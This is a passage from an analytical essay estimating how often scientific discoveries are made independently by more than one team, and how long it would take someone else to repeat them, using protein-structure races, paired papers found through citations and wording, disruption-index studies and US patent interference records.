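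Even the 7% figure leaves out teams that quit before depositing anything. Projects take an average of 16.8 months to go from data collection to deposit. Rivals beat 979 teams in the 6.5 months after deposit, so if rivals finish at a steady rate, they should have beaten about 2,500 in the earlier stage. The archive has only 1,778 such teams. The other 750 or so may have given up, which would mean that about three in ten teams quit without depositing when a rival beats them mid-project. This estimate is rough because the average times come from all projects, and racing teams may work faster.

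### The time between rival teams

When both teams had already deposited their structures, the loser's came out an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's. The average gap was about a month in the closest third of races and about eight months in the most widely spaced third.

No gap in this record can exceed twelve months, because the loser has to deposit before the winner's release and the archive publishes every structure within a year of deposit. If every structure took exactly 6.5 months to come out and rivals deposited at random moments within that time, the average gap would be 3.5 months with near-ties removed. Real review times vary, which raises the average, so we would expect about four months even if most structures would have gone decades without a second discoverer.

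If there were 318 near-ties, including them would bring the average gap down to about 3.6 months. But some of these are ties because an editor chose to publish two rival papers in the same issue, so the two teams may have finished at different times.

The gaps are much longer for teams beaten before they deposited their structures, which came out an average of 2.13 years after the winner's. But these teams had seen the winner's result and changed their plans. They spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten after deposit, and they more often solved several structures for one paper. They also focused less on describing the protein's shape and more on explaining what it does. More of them used molecular replacement, a technique that starts from a known structure of a similar protein, such as the one the winner had just provided.

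Hill and Stein use a small model to show why a beaten team might speed up or slow down. The team has reason to hurry because credit for second place shrinks with time, but extra work makes its paper more valuable. In their numerical example, a scientist who would have spent one unit of time on a project spends 0.70 if she is scooped at the outset. If the rival's paper also halves the cost of the work, she spends 1.58.

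So 2.13 years overstates how long these teams would have taken if nobody had beaten them. An average team beaten partway between data collection and deposit had perhaps eight months of work left, or more if it was on a long project, and then a 6.5-month wait for publication. At its normal pace, it would probably have published about fifteen months after the winner. Neither the four-month average for finished projects nor the two-year average for unfinished ones measures this delay.

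### What second place costs

Scientists who expect no credit for second place have little reason to finish, so the penalty for losing a race affects how many twin discoveries are recorded. The penalty is moderate for teams that had already deposited their structures. Hill and Stein estimate that the losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winning paper in its first five years, which splits the pair's citations about 56 to 44. Of the losing projects, 85% were still published, compared with 88% of the winners.

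Most of the citation penalty comes from publishing in a less prominent journal. Between papers in the same journal, the penalty is only 4%. It also grows with the gap. Teams that published within a month of the winner got about as many citations as the winner, while those that published eight months later got half as many. The delay may not account for the whole difference, because some of the slower teams may have had weaker papers or less interest in publishing them.

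Structural biologists expect much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, about 9% of those they contacted, and asked them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27%, and expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning one. The chance was 8% in the closest comparison the archive allows, which covers races where one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team learned early that it had been beaten.

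Structural biologists overestimate the risk of being scooped about threefold, which weakens Merton's argument from scientists' constant worry about priority. Some of them may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap that Hill and Stein's definition leaves out. Scientists can also sensibly worry about an unlikely event that would spoil two years' work, so widespread worry is compatible with a low share of duplicated work.

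### Important problems attract more rivals

Structures that two or more teams raced to solve drew an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Nearly 15% of them were among the most-cited tenth of papers for their year, compared with 8% of the rest. The race itself might have produced some of the extra citations, but a losing team's paper could add only one, and only a third of those papers cited the first team's.

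A better test is whether scientists could see beforehand that a structure would matter. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how many citations each structure would get using only what a researcher would have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of existing papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60%.

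Hagstrom's survey found a similar pattern, with highly cited scientists reporting that they were scooped more often. This is weaker evidence than the protein structures provide, because highly cited scientists also tend to publish more and so have more results that could be scooped. The protein structure data compare individual projects, so how much each scientist publishes matters less.

The increase is real, but it is still unusual for two teams to solve an important structure independently at about the same time. Even the 8% risk in the comparison with leading journals would mean an average delay of about six years if it stayed constant, which is long for a fast-moving field but much less than the 22 years for structures in general. We also can't use the protein data to judge discoveries whose value nobody foresaw, because Hill and Stein's measure is based on what people already knew to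 be interesting.

### How hurrying affects the gaps

Scientists also finished promising structures over two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which scientists weigh the benefit of more careful work against the risk that someone else will publish first. In their model, important projects attract more rivals, so scientists rush them.

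Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between importance and low quality was weaker in their work, as we would expect if competition is part of the cause. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers from several fields, and those led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks. A simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* produced a similar result, with simulated scientists moving toward smaller samples when the rewards went to whoever was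 first.

Hurrying often shortens the gap between rivals, but not always. Suppose two teams start on the same day and would take 18 and 24 months without pressure, so they finish six months apart. If each saves two months, the gap is still six months. If each cuts its time by a tenth, the gap falls to 5.4 months. If only the slower team fears a rival and saves two months, it falls to four. Hill and Stein measured how much faster people finish promising projects but not which rival speeds up more, so we can't say how much hurrying affected the four-month average.

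The replacement delay changes only if the second team was hurrying because of the first. Structural biologists seldom know who their rivals are or how far along they are, so removing one rival might make little difference to anyone's pace. In a field with only two serious teams that know about each other, removing one could let the other slow down, and the recorded gap would then underestimate the delay.

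A rushed first result may also save other researchers less time than the gap between discoveries suggests, because they may need a better version before they can use the structure. Hill and Stein found that later deposits of the same protein eventually recovered most of the quality lost to rushing.

### When the target is known in advance

Structural biologists usually know which protein they want to solve and how they will do it. They used x-ray crystallography for 91% of the structures. Two competent teams working on the same protein should arrive at nearly the same shape. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can use different methods in different places and reach different answers, so the first doesn't necessarily scoop the second.

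A known target makes duplication easier in one way, because several teams can choose the same protein before anyone has solved it, whereas no one can race toward a phenomenon that no one suspects. We should therefore expect discoveries that depend on noticing something odd or asking a new question to be duplicated less often, and after longer delays. These duplicates are also harder to recognize, since no archive groups matching ideas together.

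But structural biologists also have many targets to choose from, which keeps duplication down. If a thousand teams each picked one of 30,000 proteins at random, a team would have about a 3% chance of sharing its target with at least one other team. If the field had only 500 open problems, the chance would be 86%. The low share among protein structures may therefore reflect how thinly teams are spread across targets more than how hard it is to replace a team.

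AI research has both kinds of target. Laboratories trying to raise their scores on the same public benchmark have a known goal, as structural biologists do, but far fewer goals to choose from, so duplication could be much more common than 5%. A new training method, however, can't be on a list of targets until someone thinks of it. The Protein Data Bank has no equivalent of that case, because it records the structures people solved with crystallography, not how long it would have taken someone else to invent crystallography itself.

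## Pairs of papers found through citations and wording

Most fields have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, so researchers have to find duplicates in other ways. Some have looked at how later scientists cite papers, and others at when new technical words appear.

### Looking for shared credit

Scientists who mention a discovery usually cite every team that made it. The sociologist Susan Cozzens noticed this when she studied the opiate receptor, the molecule morphine acts on, which four teams discovered at about the same time. The scientists she interviewed called proper citation a moral obligation. One citation is enough to support the factual claim, so two in the same parentheses suggest that the writer is dividing the credit.

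Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, used this habit to search for paper twins, which are two papers that report the same discovery independently at about the same time. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, describes an earlier version of the method step by step. He started with 42,106 articles from fifteen leading journals and listed every pair of papers that at least one of those articles cited together. Then he removed the pairs that were unlikely to be twins.

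| Test | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| At least one article cites both | 17,050,914 |
| Published no more than one calendar year apart | 3,838,265 |
| No author in common | 3,540,463 |
| Each paper has at least five citations | 449,417 |
| More than half of the articles citing either paper cite both | 2,320 |
| Enough text available to check the parentheses | 1,825 |
| Always cited side by side when cited together | 720 |

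The strictest test requires that more than half of the articles citing at least one of the two papers cite both. Suppose 40 articles cite one paper, 35 cite the other, and 30 cite both. Then 45 articles cite at least one, and the overlap is 30 / 45, or 67%, so the pair passes. The average overlap among the 449,417 pairs that reached this stage was 7.3%.

Bikard designed his search to avoid false twins and accepted that it would miss many real ones. It would probably have missed the discovery of the opiate receptor. Of the 510 citations to at least one of the four teams' papers, 269 credited only one team, so only 47% credited more than one. His interviews with scientists also turned up real twins that the search had missed.

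Bikard checked the 720 pairs in two other ways. PubMed can rank papers by how closely their language resembles that of a given paper. For 42% of the pairs he could check, the two papers were next to each other in the ranking, and for 90% they were fewer than ten places apart. He also picked ten authors at random and asked them how they had made their discovery. Nine mentioned the other team's paper without prompting. When he asked the tenth why he hadn't, the man said angrily that his idea had been stolen.

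The tenth author's paper still counts as a twin, because other scientists divide the credit whether or not he agrees. Several other scientists also accused their rivals of theft. If any of them were right, the gap between those two papers is only the time it took to copy the result.

Bikard published four measures of how alike the two papers are for the larger set of 10,927 pairs, so that other researchers can set their own standard. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the measures are how often later papers cite the two together, how similar their wording is, how many months apart they came out, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

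The set is less useful for estimating how common twins are. Clancy divides the 10,927 pairs by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed and gets about 0.03%, but he warns against treating this as a rate, because many of those papers have too few citations for Bikard's method to test. He thinks the true rate is still well below 3% if at least one paper in a hundred could be tested. But if exactly one in a hundred could be tested, the number of pairs would be 3.7% of the number of testable papers. About four in a hundred would have to be testable for the rate to be below 1%, and even then the strict tests would have missed some twins.

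### Why the gaps are under two months

The two papers in each of the 720 pairs came out an average of 1.8 months apart. In 373 pairs (52%), both papers appeared in the same month, and in 267 of those (37% of all pairs) they appeared in the same issue of the same journal. In the remaining 347 pairs, the papers came out about 3.7 months apart on average.

Bikard takes the short gaps as evidence that the twins are real, since he would expect unrelated papers to be at least six months apart. This is reasonable because, if journals published at a steady pace, unrelated pairs that passed his test on dates would be about nine months apart.

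But 1.8 months can't be the average replacement delay. At that rate, someone else would repeat 99.9% of undisclosed discoveries within a year, whereas the duplicated share for protein structures was between 2.5% and 5% over about six months. For both figures to be right, biomedical research as a whole would have to be enormously more crowded than structural biology. It is much more likely that Bikard's method leaves out the longer gaps.

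The test on dates removed 13.2 million pairs, more than three quarters of the total. Nearly all of these were surely unrelated papers that someone happened to cite together. But if a team had independently repeated a discovery three years later, the test would have removed that pair too. The longest gap that can pass is 23 months, between a paper from January of one year and another from December of the next. A pair from December 2001 and January 2003 fails, although the papers are only 13 months apart.

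The citation test would exclude pairs with long gaps even without a rule on dates. Among the protein structures, a team that published eight months after its rival got about half as many citations. Even if every article that cited the slower team also cited the faster one, the overlap would be only about 50%, and Bikard requires more than 50%. If biomedical scientists share credit as structural biologists do, a typical pair more than eight months apart would fail the test, even if the two teams worked independently.

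Editors also shorten the gaps by printing rival papers together. In one of Bikard's examples, three teams found that killer T cells respond properly to a second infection only if helper T cells were present during the first. A team in La Jolla submitted its paper to *Nature* on 3 December 2002, and the journal published it on 20 February 2003. Teams in Philadelphia and Seattle submitted theirs to *Science*, one on 13 January and the other on 11 February, and the journal published both on 11 April. The gap between the two *Science* papers is zero by publication and 29 days by submission.

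All three teams had submitted their papers before any of them appeared in print. A fourth team that was six months behind would probably have dropped the problem after reading *Nature*, or published late and got little of the credit. Either way, the long gap would not appear in Bikard's list.

### Whether a twin would have done as well

Even when two papers report the same discovery, people may use one more than the other. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, used such pairs, or twins, to test whether companies overlook discoveries from universities outside the main centers of commercial research in a field. Their method relies on a US Patent Office rule that inventors don't have to cite more than one source for the same earlier finding, so they can cite just one twin.

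For example, the August 1998 issue of *Cell* contained papers by a Boston team and a Dallas team that had each identified the same protein involved in cell death. Patents cited the Boston paper more often. Across 146 discoveries, a paper from outside a commercial center was about 10% less likely to be cited in a company's patent than its twin from inside one.

The effect of a discovery can also depend on who makes it. In his thesis, Bikard compared 39 discoveries that university and company teams had made simultaneously. The company teams went on to produce more than three times as many inventions from them. Without the company teams, the scientific results would have arrived at almost the same time, but some of the products might have arrived later. We can't say how much later, because other companies would have had more reason to develop the results if no rival was already doing so.

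### New words that appear in the same year

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) used vocabulary to search for duplicate discoveries in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*. Evolutionary medicine uses the theory of evolution to explain disease. It often borrows ideas from other fields, usually along with the words for them.

According to Clancy, Painter and his coauthors listed technical words that had appeared in the field between 1991 and 2006. They then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011 and kept those that came up again in a later year. Suppose no paper in the field had used the word "biofilm" before 2009, two papers used it that year, and another used it in 2010. The two papers from 2009 would count as a simultaneous introduction.

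Of the 3,488 new words they kept, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery, because the same author may have published two papers with the same new word. He finds 2–3% plausible, but this is a guess based partly on the studies of scientists and proteins, so it doesn't independently support those studies.

Painter and colleagues also checked citations and coauthorship for a small group of simultaneous papers and found that 19 out of 22 were independent of one another. The same proportion would reduce the 5.6% to 4.9%, but it may not apply to the full set of 197 words. According to Clancy, the closer analysis focused on five important words that several distinct people had introduced. If the 22 papers come from that group, they can't be used to estimate how many of the 197 words came from a single author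 repeating herself. Two authors with no citations or colleagues in common could also have picked up a word at the same conference.

The method gives only the year of each introduction, so it can't measure gaps in months. It also misses some short gaps, because two papers six months apart have only an even chance of falling in the same calendar year. On average, about six months of the year remain after the first paper appears, and a second paper has to match it in that time. With the constant-rate formula, 5.6% in six months implies a mean replacement delay of about nine years, and 2.5% implies about twenty.

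These delays are reliable only if a new word marks a new discovery. Two papers could use the same word to make quite different arguments, or make the same argument in different words. A word also stops counting as new once it is in the record, so a scientist who had missed the 2009 papers and independently brought "biofilm" into the field in 2011 wouldn't be counted.

### Papers that displace the same predecessor

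Li and colleagues use a measure called the disruption index to look for papers that made the same earlier paper obsolete. They set no limit on the time between two discoveries.

To calculate a paper's disruption index, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both it and its references (*j*), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (*k*). The index is

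*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

Suppose 70 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references. Then *D* = (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.6. A high value means that most papers citing the new paper don't cite the older work. Li and his coauthors show that *D* depends mainly on how the new paper's citations compare with those of its most-cited reference, because that reference typically receives about 40% of the citations to all the references.

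They then treat two high-scoring papers as duplicates if they have the same most-cited reference. In one of their examples, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked the results of Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof. Church used a notation called lambda calculus in 1936, and Turing used an imaginary computing machine in a 1937 paper. The argument is that mathematicians would have used Church's version if they hadn't had Turing's.

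Li and his coauthors selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2 from more than 40 million journal articles. They counted how many of these displaced each earlier paper. Price and Simonton's Poisson model predicts that large groups of papers displacing the same one are extremely rare, but Li's team found far more of them than the model predicts. The team found the same pattern in Merton's list, Simonton's list and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

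Bikard's earlier search is another check because it used neither the disruption index nor historical lists. He found 505 doublets, 63 triplets, 12 quadruplets and one quintuplet. (These add up to 581, three more than his stated total.) A Poisson distribution that matches the doublets and triplets predicts five or six quadruplets, about half as many as he found. The numbers are small, but they also suggest a longer tail than the Poisson distribution has.

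We would expect a long tail if some problems attract many teams and most attract very few. Alternatively, the discoveries in a large group may influence one another, as when a first success persuades other teams that a problem is worth their time. The later discoveries would then be evidence that the problem had become fashionable, and some might never have happened without the first.

Their own citation data could also have a duller explanation. A few papers in every field get an enormous number of citations, so many later papers will have one of them as their most-cited reference. This alone could produce large groups, even if no two papers in a group reported the same discovery. But it can't explain the long tails in the historical lists or the protein data.

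Li and his coauthors conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable even though the Poisson model is wrong. Neither a long tail nor a Poisson distribution would establish inevitability. They also don't report what share of discoveries was duplicated or how much time separated the duplicates.

### Displacing the same paper with different discoveries

Li and his coauthors compare a disruptive paper to the light bulb, which replaced the candle. Gas lamps also replaced candles, but inventing the gas lamp was not the same as inventing the light bulb. The two were substitutes for a household that wanted to read in the evening, but a gas lamp would have been useless to a company that wanted to build electrical products in 1880.

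There is fairly good evidence that high-scoring papers address the same problems as their predecessors. Li and his coauthors sorted papers into 292 fields and found that 62% of the top-scoring papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% of papers paired at random. But the other 38% weren't even in the same broad field as the paper they had supposedly displaced. Two papers, one in genetics and one in economics, could displace the same statistical method and have nothing else in common.

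Even their best example is not straightforward. Church and Turing both showed that no general procedure can decide whether a mathematical statement is valid, and a mathematician who needed that result could have cited either. But in their instructions for a language model that classifies papers, Li and his coauthors described Turing's approach as quite different from Church's and gave it as an example of a new theory. Turing's machine did give people something to work with that Church's lambda calculus didn't, and the replacement delay could be much longer for the machine than for the result.

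The method also can't guarantee independence. Because it sets no limit on the gap, it could pair a 1937 paper with a 1967 paper that displaced the same predecessor, even if the later paper's author had spent years studying the earlier one. Li and his coauthors also give the structure of DNA as an example. Watson and Crick's paper and Franklin and Gosling's paper, both published in *Nature* in 1953, displaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. Li and his coauthors call Franklin and Gosling's proposal independent, but Watson had seen one of the x-ray photographs from Franklin's work before he and Crick finished their model.

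Without a time limit, the pairs can therefore include long gaps, but also teams that built on the first discovery. Bikard's limit excludes both the long gaps and most of those teams. Citations alone aren't enough to identify such teams, because they don't record what the second team knew when it did the work.

The index can also miss important papers. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in modern language models, has a *D* of only 0.03, far below the cutoff of 0.2. So this data would not include any team that was about to publish the same idea.

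### Twins that cite each other

In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out a more serious problem with how the disruption index scores twins. Suppose two teams make the same discovery, and 100 later papers cite both of them and nothing older. Each team's paper has a *D* of 1, the highest possible score. If one team had added a note citing the other, all 100 later papers would cite both that team's paper and one of its references. The citing paper's *D* would fall from 1 to −1, the lowest possible score.

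This happened to one of the best-known simultaneous discoveries in physics. On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced that they had found the same new particle, the J/ψ meson. They published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. One of the papers has a *D* of −0.64, but it would have had 0.80 without those citations. The *D* of Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles get their mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited a similar paper by François Englert and Robert Brout.

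Both of these papers would have passed Li and his coauthors' cutoff of 0.2 if they hadn't cited the other team. The cutoff therefore tends to remove pairs in which at least one team acknowledged the other, which are often the pairs we can be most confident about. Kim and her coauthors looked at the ten Nobel Prize-winning papers for which their measure differed most from the disruption index. Each was one of two or more papers reporting the same breakthrough, either from rival teams or from the same authors.

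Their alternative gives each paper two lists of numbers, called vectors, which they calculate by following citations through the whole network. The past vector reflects the work a paper builds on, and the future vector the work that builds on it. Disruptiveness is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The real vectors have 100 numbers, but the formula works the same way with two. If both vectors are (1, 0), they point the same way and the score is 0, meaning later research carries on much as before. If the future vector is (0, 1) instead, the vectors are at right angles and the score is 1. A single extra citation barely changes either vector, and the two J/ψ papers score 0.99 and 0.97.

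To find twins, Kim and her coauthors compared papers' future vectors, since scientists should use two reports of the same discovery in similar ways. Among 332,518 physics papers, they found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other. They then checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations.

Of the 80 papers, 34 mentioned an independent discovery by the other team. In one, the authors noted that they had recently become aware of similar work by another group. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over two papers, and the remaining 16 weren't simultaneous discoveries. Kim and her coauthors count the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 80%. Only the 34 independent papers matter for replacement delays, so the success rate for that purpose is 43%.

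If 43% of all the candidates were independent twins, about 2.4% of the discoveries in these physics journals would have a twin from the same year. This is close to the figure for protein structures, but I wouldn't rely on it. The papers they checked were among the most cited, and important discoveries tend to attract more rivals, so the true share among ordinary papers may be lower. But the search misses any twin that has a closer neighbor or was published in a different calendar year.

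Papers that report the same discovery often cite different earlier work. Only 36% of the pairs that Kim and her coauthors count as simultaneous discoveries (including pairs by the same authors) were also closest to each other by their past vectors. Requiring two papers to have the same most-cited reference, as Li and colleagues do, could therefore exclude many real duplicates.

A search for pairs of papers within a single year would miss the independent discoveries behind the electroweak theory, which unites two of the fundamental forces of physics. Sheldon Glashow proposed an early version in 1961, and Abdus Salam and John Ward developed a similar idea in 1964 without knowing about his. In 1967 Steven Weinberg added an explanation of how the particles get their mass, and Salam did so independently in 1968. Weinberg had cited Glashow, so the six years between their papers are partly the time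 it took to improve on a known idea, unlike the three years between Glashow's paper and Salam and Ward's.

The table compares the searches. Only the study of new words gives a share directly, and none of the searches gives a reliable distribution of long gaps.

| Study | Share or count | Time window | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikard, earlier search | 720 pairs, 1.8 months apart on average | No more than one calendar year apart | Excludes late discoverers, who get less of the credit |
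| Bikard, PubMed search | 10,927 pairs | Users can set their own limit | Can test only papers with enough citations |
| Painter and colleagues | 5.6% of new words; Clancy suggests 2–3% | Same calendar year | Counts words, and may count the same author twice |
| Li and colleagues | 12,564 papers searched; no duplicated share | No limit on the gap | Includes successors and different solutions; loses twins that cite each other |
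| Kim and colleagues | 18,417 candidate pairs; 34 of 80 papers checked were independent | Same calendar year | Includes pairs by the same authors; only highly cited papers checked |

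## Patent records

Two teams that make the same discovery can each publish a paper, but only one can get the patent. Most countries give it to whoever files first. The United States gave it to whoever invented first, until the rule changed in March 2013. When two applications claimed the same thing, the US Patent Office held a patent interference to decide which applicant had invented it first. Both sides submitted evidence such as dated laboratory notebooks and testimony from colleagues. Three judges decided who had first had the idea and who had first got it to work.

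The files are useful because they can contain invention dates, which can lead to different conclusions from filing dates. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) describes a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye. Both sides had found that an electrical discharge strengthens the bond between the lens and the struts that hold it in place. A team at the company Allergan had the idea in 1985 and got it to work in December 1987. Larry Blake, who owned a small company in the same city, had the idea and got it to work in August 1987. If we date the invention by the idea, Allergan was about two years ahead, but if we date it by the working method, Blake was four months ahead. The judges chose Blake because the Allergan team couldn't show that it had worked diligently on the idea between August and December.

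Blake had also been a consultant at Allergan until April 1987. He worked on something else, but employees testified that anyone could walk in and out of the building where the team did its experiments. If he picked up the idea there, neither gap shows how much later the discovery would have come without Allergan.

In a patent dispute over a machine for making canapés, an inventor named Lutzker had the machine working in early 1976 but didn't file for a patent until late 1980. A rival named Plet had filed in March 1980. Although she filed less than a year before Lutzker, she invented the machine about four years after he did. The court ruled against Lutzker because he had waited so long to file. If Plet knew nothing of his machine, the four years are close to the time it would have taken someone else to invent it without him.

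### Gaps between rival applications

*Competition, innovation and racing for priority* (Cohen and Ishii, 2005) has the best figures on gaps. Cohen and Ishii collected the files of 668 interferences from a random half of those declared between 1988 and 1994. In the 584 cases in their main analysis, the rivals' filing dates were an average of 0.92 years (about eleven months) apart, and the longest gap was ten and a half years. They don't give a median, but the standard deviation (1.13 years) is larger than the mean, so a few long gaps must raise the average. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution, the median would be about eight months.

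The later applicant won 32% of the cases in which one side was awarded the invention. If those outcomes were right, filing dates give the wrong order of invention in about a third of these cases. The outcomes weren't always right, because the rules of the period stopped foreign inventors from using some evidence of work done abroad. Lemley and Chien (2003), in *Are the U.S. Patent Priority Rules Really Necessary?*, also concluded that rewarding the first inventor rather than the first to file significantly changed the results of individual cases.

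Truncation affects the eleven-month average too. The Patent Office kept these applications secret until it granted a patent, and a rival who filed more than a year after the grant technically lost the right to an interference. Cohen and Ishii point out that their cases include only close races in which neither side gave up. Eleven months is roughly what we would expect in any slow field with a two-year disclosure window.

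(Ganguli and colleagues describe an even tighter rule, under which two pending applications had to be no more than three months apart. That is hard to square with an average of eleven months. Part of the explanation may be that Cohen and Ishii's dates often go back to an earlier application, abroad or in the United States, that covered the same invention.)

Competition also shortened some of the gaps. Cohen and Ishii argue that an established company may prefer to delay a new product, and its patent application, if the product would take sales from an existing one, but that the company has a reason to hurry when a rival files. Cohen and Ishii can't observe how long the company would have waited, so they infer it from who won. A longer filing gap made the later applicant less likely to win, and each year of the gap mattered about three times as much when that applicant looked like an established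 company. In their model, this is because the company had already cut a planned three-year delay to one year.

Established companies in this position filed an average of 1.14 years after their rivals. The model implies that without the rival, they would have filed about 3.4 years after the rival's actual filing date, so the recorded gap is only a third of that wait. This estimate rests on 49 cases and has a large standard error, and Cohen and Ishii had to use the number of patents a company held to guess whether it was established. I am therefore more confident that the gap understates the wait than I am in the size of the difference.

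Rivals may also have started at the same time for the same reason. Kingston (2004), in *Light on simultaneous invention from US Patent Office "Interference" records*, examined 270 files in which at least one side was not American. Kingston found that the companies' research was strongly driven by the market and often had a common stimulus, such as a talk by an academic at a specialist conference. Ganguli and colleagues found that pairs of rival inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs with no dispute, which they attribute to knowledge spreading locally.

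The constant-rate assumption is less plausible when inventors are responding to the same stimulus. If a conference talk prompts five companies to work on an idea, the chance that one of them will produce the invention is high for the next year or two, then falls as they succeed or give up. The replacement delay for the first company's invention could be a few months.

### How many applications had a rival

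Cohen and Ishii estimate that 6.3 of every thousand applications that became patents were involved in an interference. The rate varied widely by field. We convert this rate to a duplicated share by counting each pair of rival applications as one invention, which roughly halves it. The last column below uses the constant-rate formula and assumes a two-year disclosure window.

| Field | Applications in an interference, per thousand | Duplicated share | Implied mean replacement delay |
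|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 3.0 | 0.15% | 1,300 years |
| All fields | 6.3 | 0.31% | 640 years |
| Chemicals | 9.2 | 0.46% | 430 years |
| Drugs | 21.3 | 1.1% | 180 years |
| Biotechnology | 49.7 | 2.5% | 77 years |

The estimate that a typical computing invention from 1990 would otherwise have taken 1,300 years is not believable. The formula depends on an accurate count of duplicates, but an interference requires two inventors who both want a patent enough to pursue it. Cohen and Ishii found high interference rates in fields where patents protect inventions well, such as drugs, and low rates where they protect them poorly, such as computers. They take this as evidence that companies race to win valuable patents.

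Differences in how readily companies in each field go to court can't explain the pattern, because computer patents led to more infringement suits than average (26 per thousand, compared with 19) but the fewest interferences. Unsettled law may explain part of the biotechnology figure. In 9 of the 49 biotechnology cases in the sample, the Patent Office eventually treated the two sides' inventions as separate.

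The later database that Ganguli and colleagues built contains 1,329 interference decisions issued between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million applications from 1996 to 2012 and gets 0.02%, about one thirtieth of Cohen and Ishii's rate. Much of the difference comes from how each study counts.

Each interference involves at least two applications, which doubles the 0.02%. Clancy describes the 6.3 million as applications that eventually succeeded, but it probably includes failed ones, because Lemley puts the number of US patents at about 200,000 a year in 2010, or 3.4 million over seventeen years at that rate. Using 3.4 million instead raises the rate to about 0.08%. The database also has only 78 cases a year, while Kingston puts the number at about 200, as do Cohen and Ishii, and the Patent Office was granting more than twice as many patents as in the late 1980s. The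 lower number of cases and the higher number of patents account for most of the remaining difference.

Only a fifth of the 1,329 cases ended with a decision about who was first. One side conceded in 59%, often in a settlement with secret terms. The judges found that the invention didn't deserve a patent in 9% of cases and that the two inventions were different in 3.5%. Clancy still gets a tiny share of duplicates after counting every case as a real one, which probably overstates the number.

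### Later applications rejected as not new

Patent examiners also reject an application if someone has already patented the invention, even many years earlier. These rejections can reveal rediscoveries that come far too late for an interference. Clancy reports that Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14% of them to reject a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty.

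Most of those rejections don't mean that someone had reinvented the whole patent. Applications contain several claims, and applicants often begin with broad ones they expect to narrow. An examiner may reject one claim and approve the rest. Clancy therefore tries to separate the rejections that ended an application from those the applicant overcame.

Clancy uses a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2014) of another 1.4 million applications. Examiners rejected 56% of them for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% never became patents. He assumes, unrealistically, that all the failures were due to lack of novelty. On that assumption, at most 57% (32 / 56) of the applications with a novelty rejection failed because of it. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8% of patents reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8% a year. Under the constant-rate formula, 8% a decade implies a mean replacement delay of about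 120 years.

Clancy gives one reason to think that 8% is too low and another to think it is too high. Many people who could have reinvented something will have searched the patents, found it and stopped, so they leave no record even though they should count as duplicates. On the other hand, some of the rejected applicants may have started from the earlier patent and failed to make their own version different enough, in which case they shouldn't count.

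The 8% isn't really an upper limit either, because the 57% is a share of applications, and several applications can run into the same patent. If three do, and each has an independent 57% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 92%. Cotropia and Schwartz's count also leaves out many early duplicates. For a patent issued in 1999, it begins nine years later, after the period when inventors were most likely to be working on the same problem independently.

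### Publishing applications after 18 months

A change in US law gives direct evidence of truncation. Starting in 2000, the Patent Office published most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted the patent, which could take years. Clancy reports that Lück and coauthors (2020) compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier publication led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with a pending one.

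After the change, inventors were more likely to find out that somebody else had already made the same invention, though they were no less capable of making it themselves. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, likewise found that publishing patents reduces technological overlap, and also that it spreads substantial knowledge. Some people who would have duplicated an invention may therefore have improved on it instead.

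The drop of 5–15% measures only part of the effect of disclosure, because the change shortened the secret period without ending it. Suppose the Patent Office takes 30 months to grant a patent, and duplicate applications arrive at a steady rate during that time. If every inventor read applications as soon as they were published and stopped work on anything already claimed, publishing at 18 months would prevent 12 / 30, or 40%, of the duplicates. A drop of 5–15% would be between an eighth and three eighths of that. Inventors who were about to file may have gone ahead anyway, and others probably never saw the applications, since searching patents well is difficult.

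Nobody could have found an application during its first 18 months, either before or after the change, and many of the other 85–95% of duplicates may date from that period. Clancy therefore goes too far in inferring that the second inventor in those cases could have found the first application by searching.

If inventors often miss what the Patent Office publishes, the disclosure window is longer than the law suggests, which lengthens the implied replacement delay. Some of the applicants rejected years later would then have made the invention independently.

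### Lemley's argument that nearly everything is simultaneous
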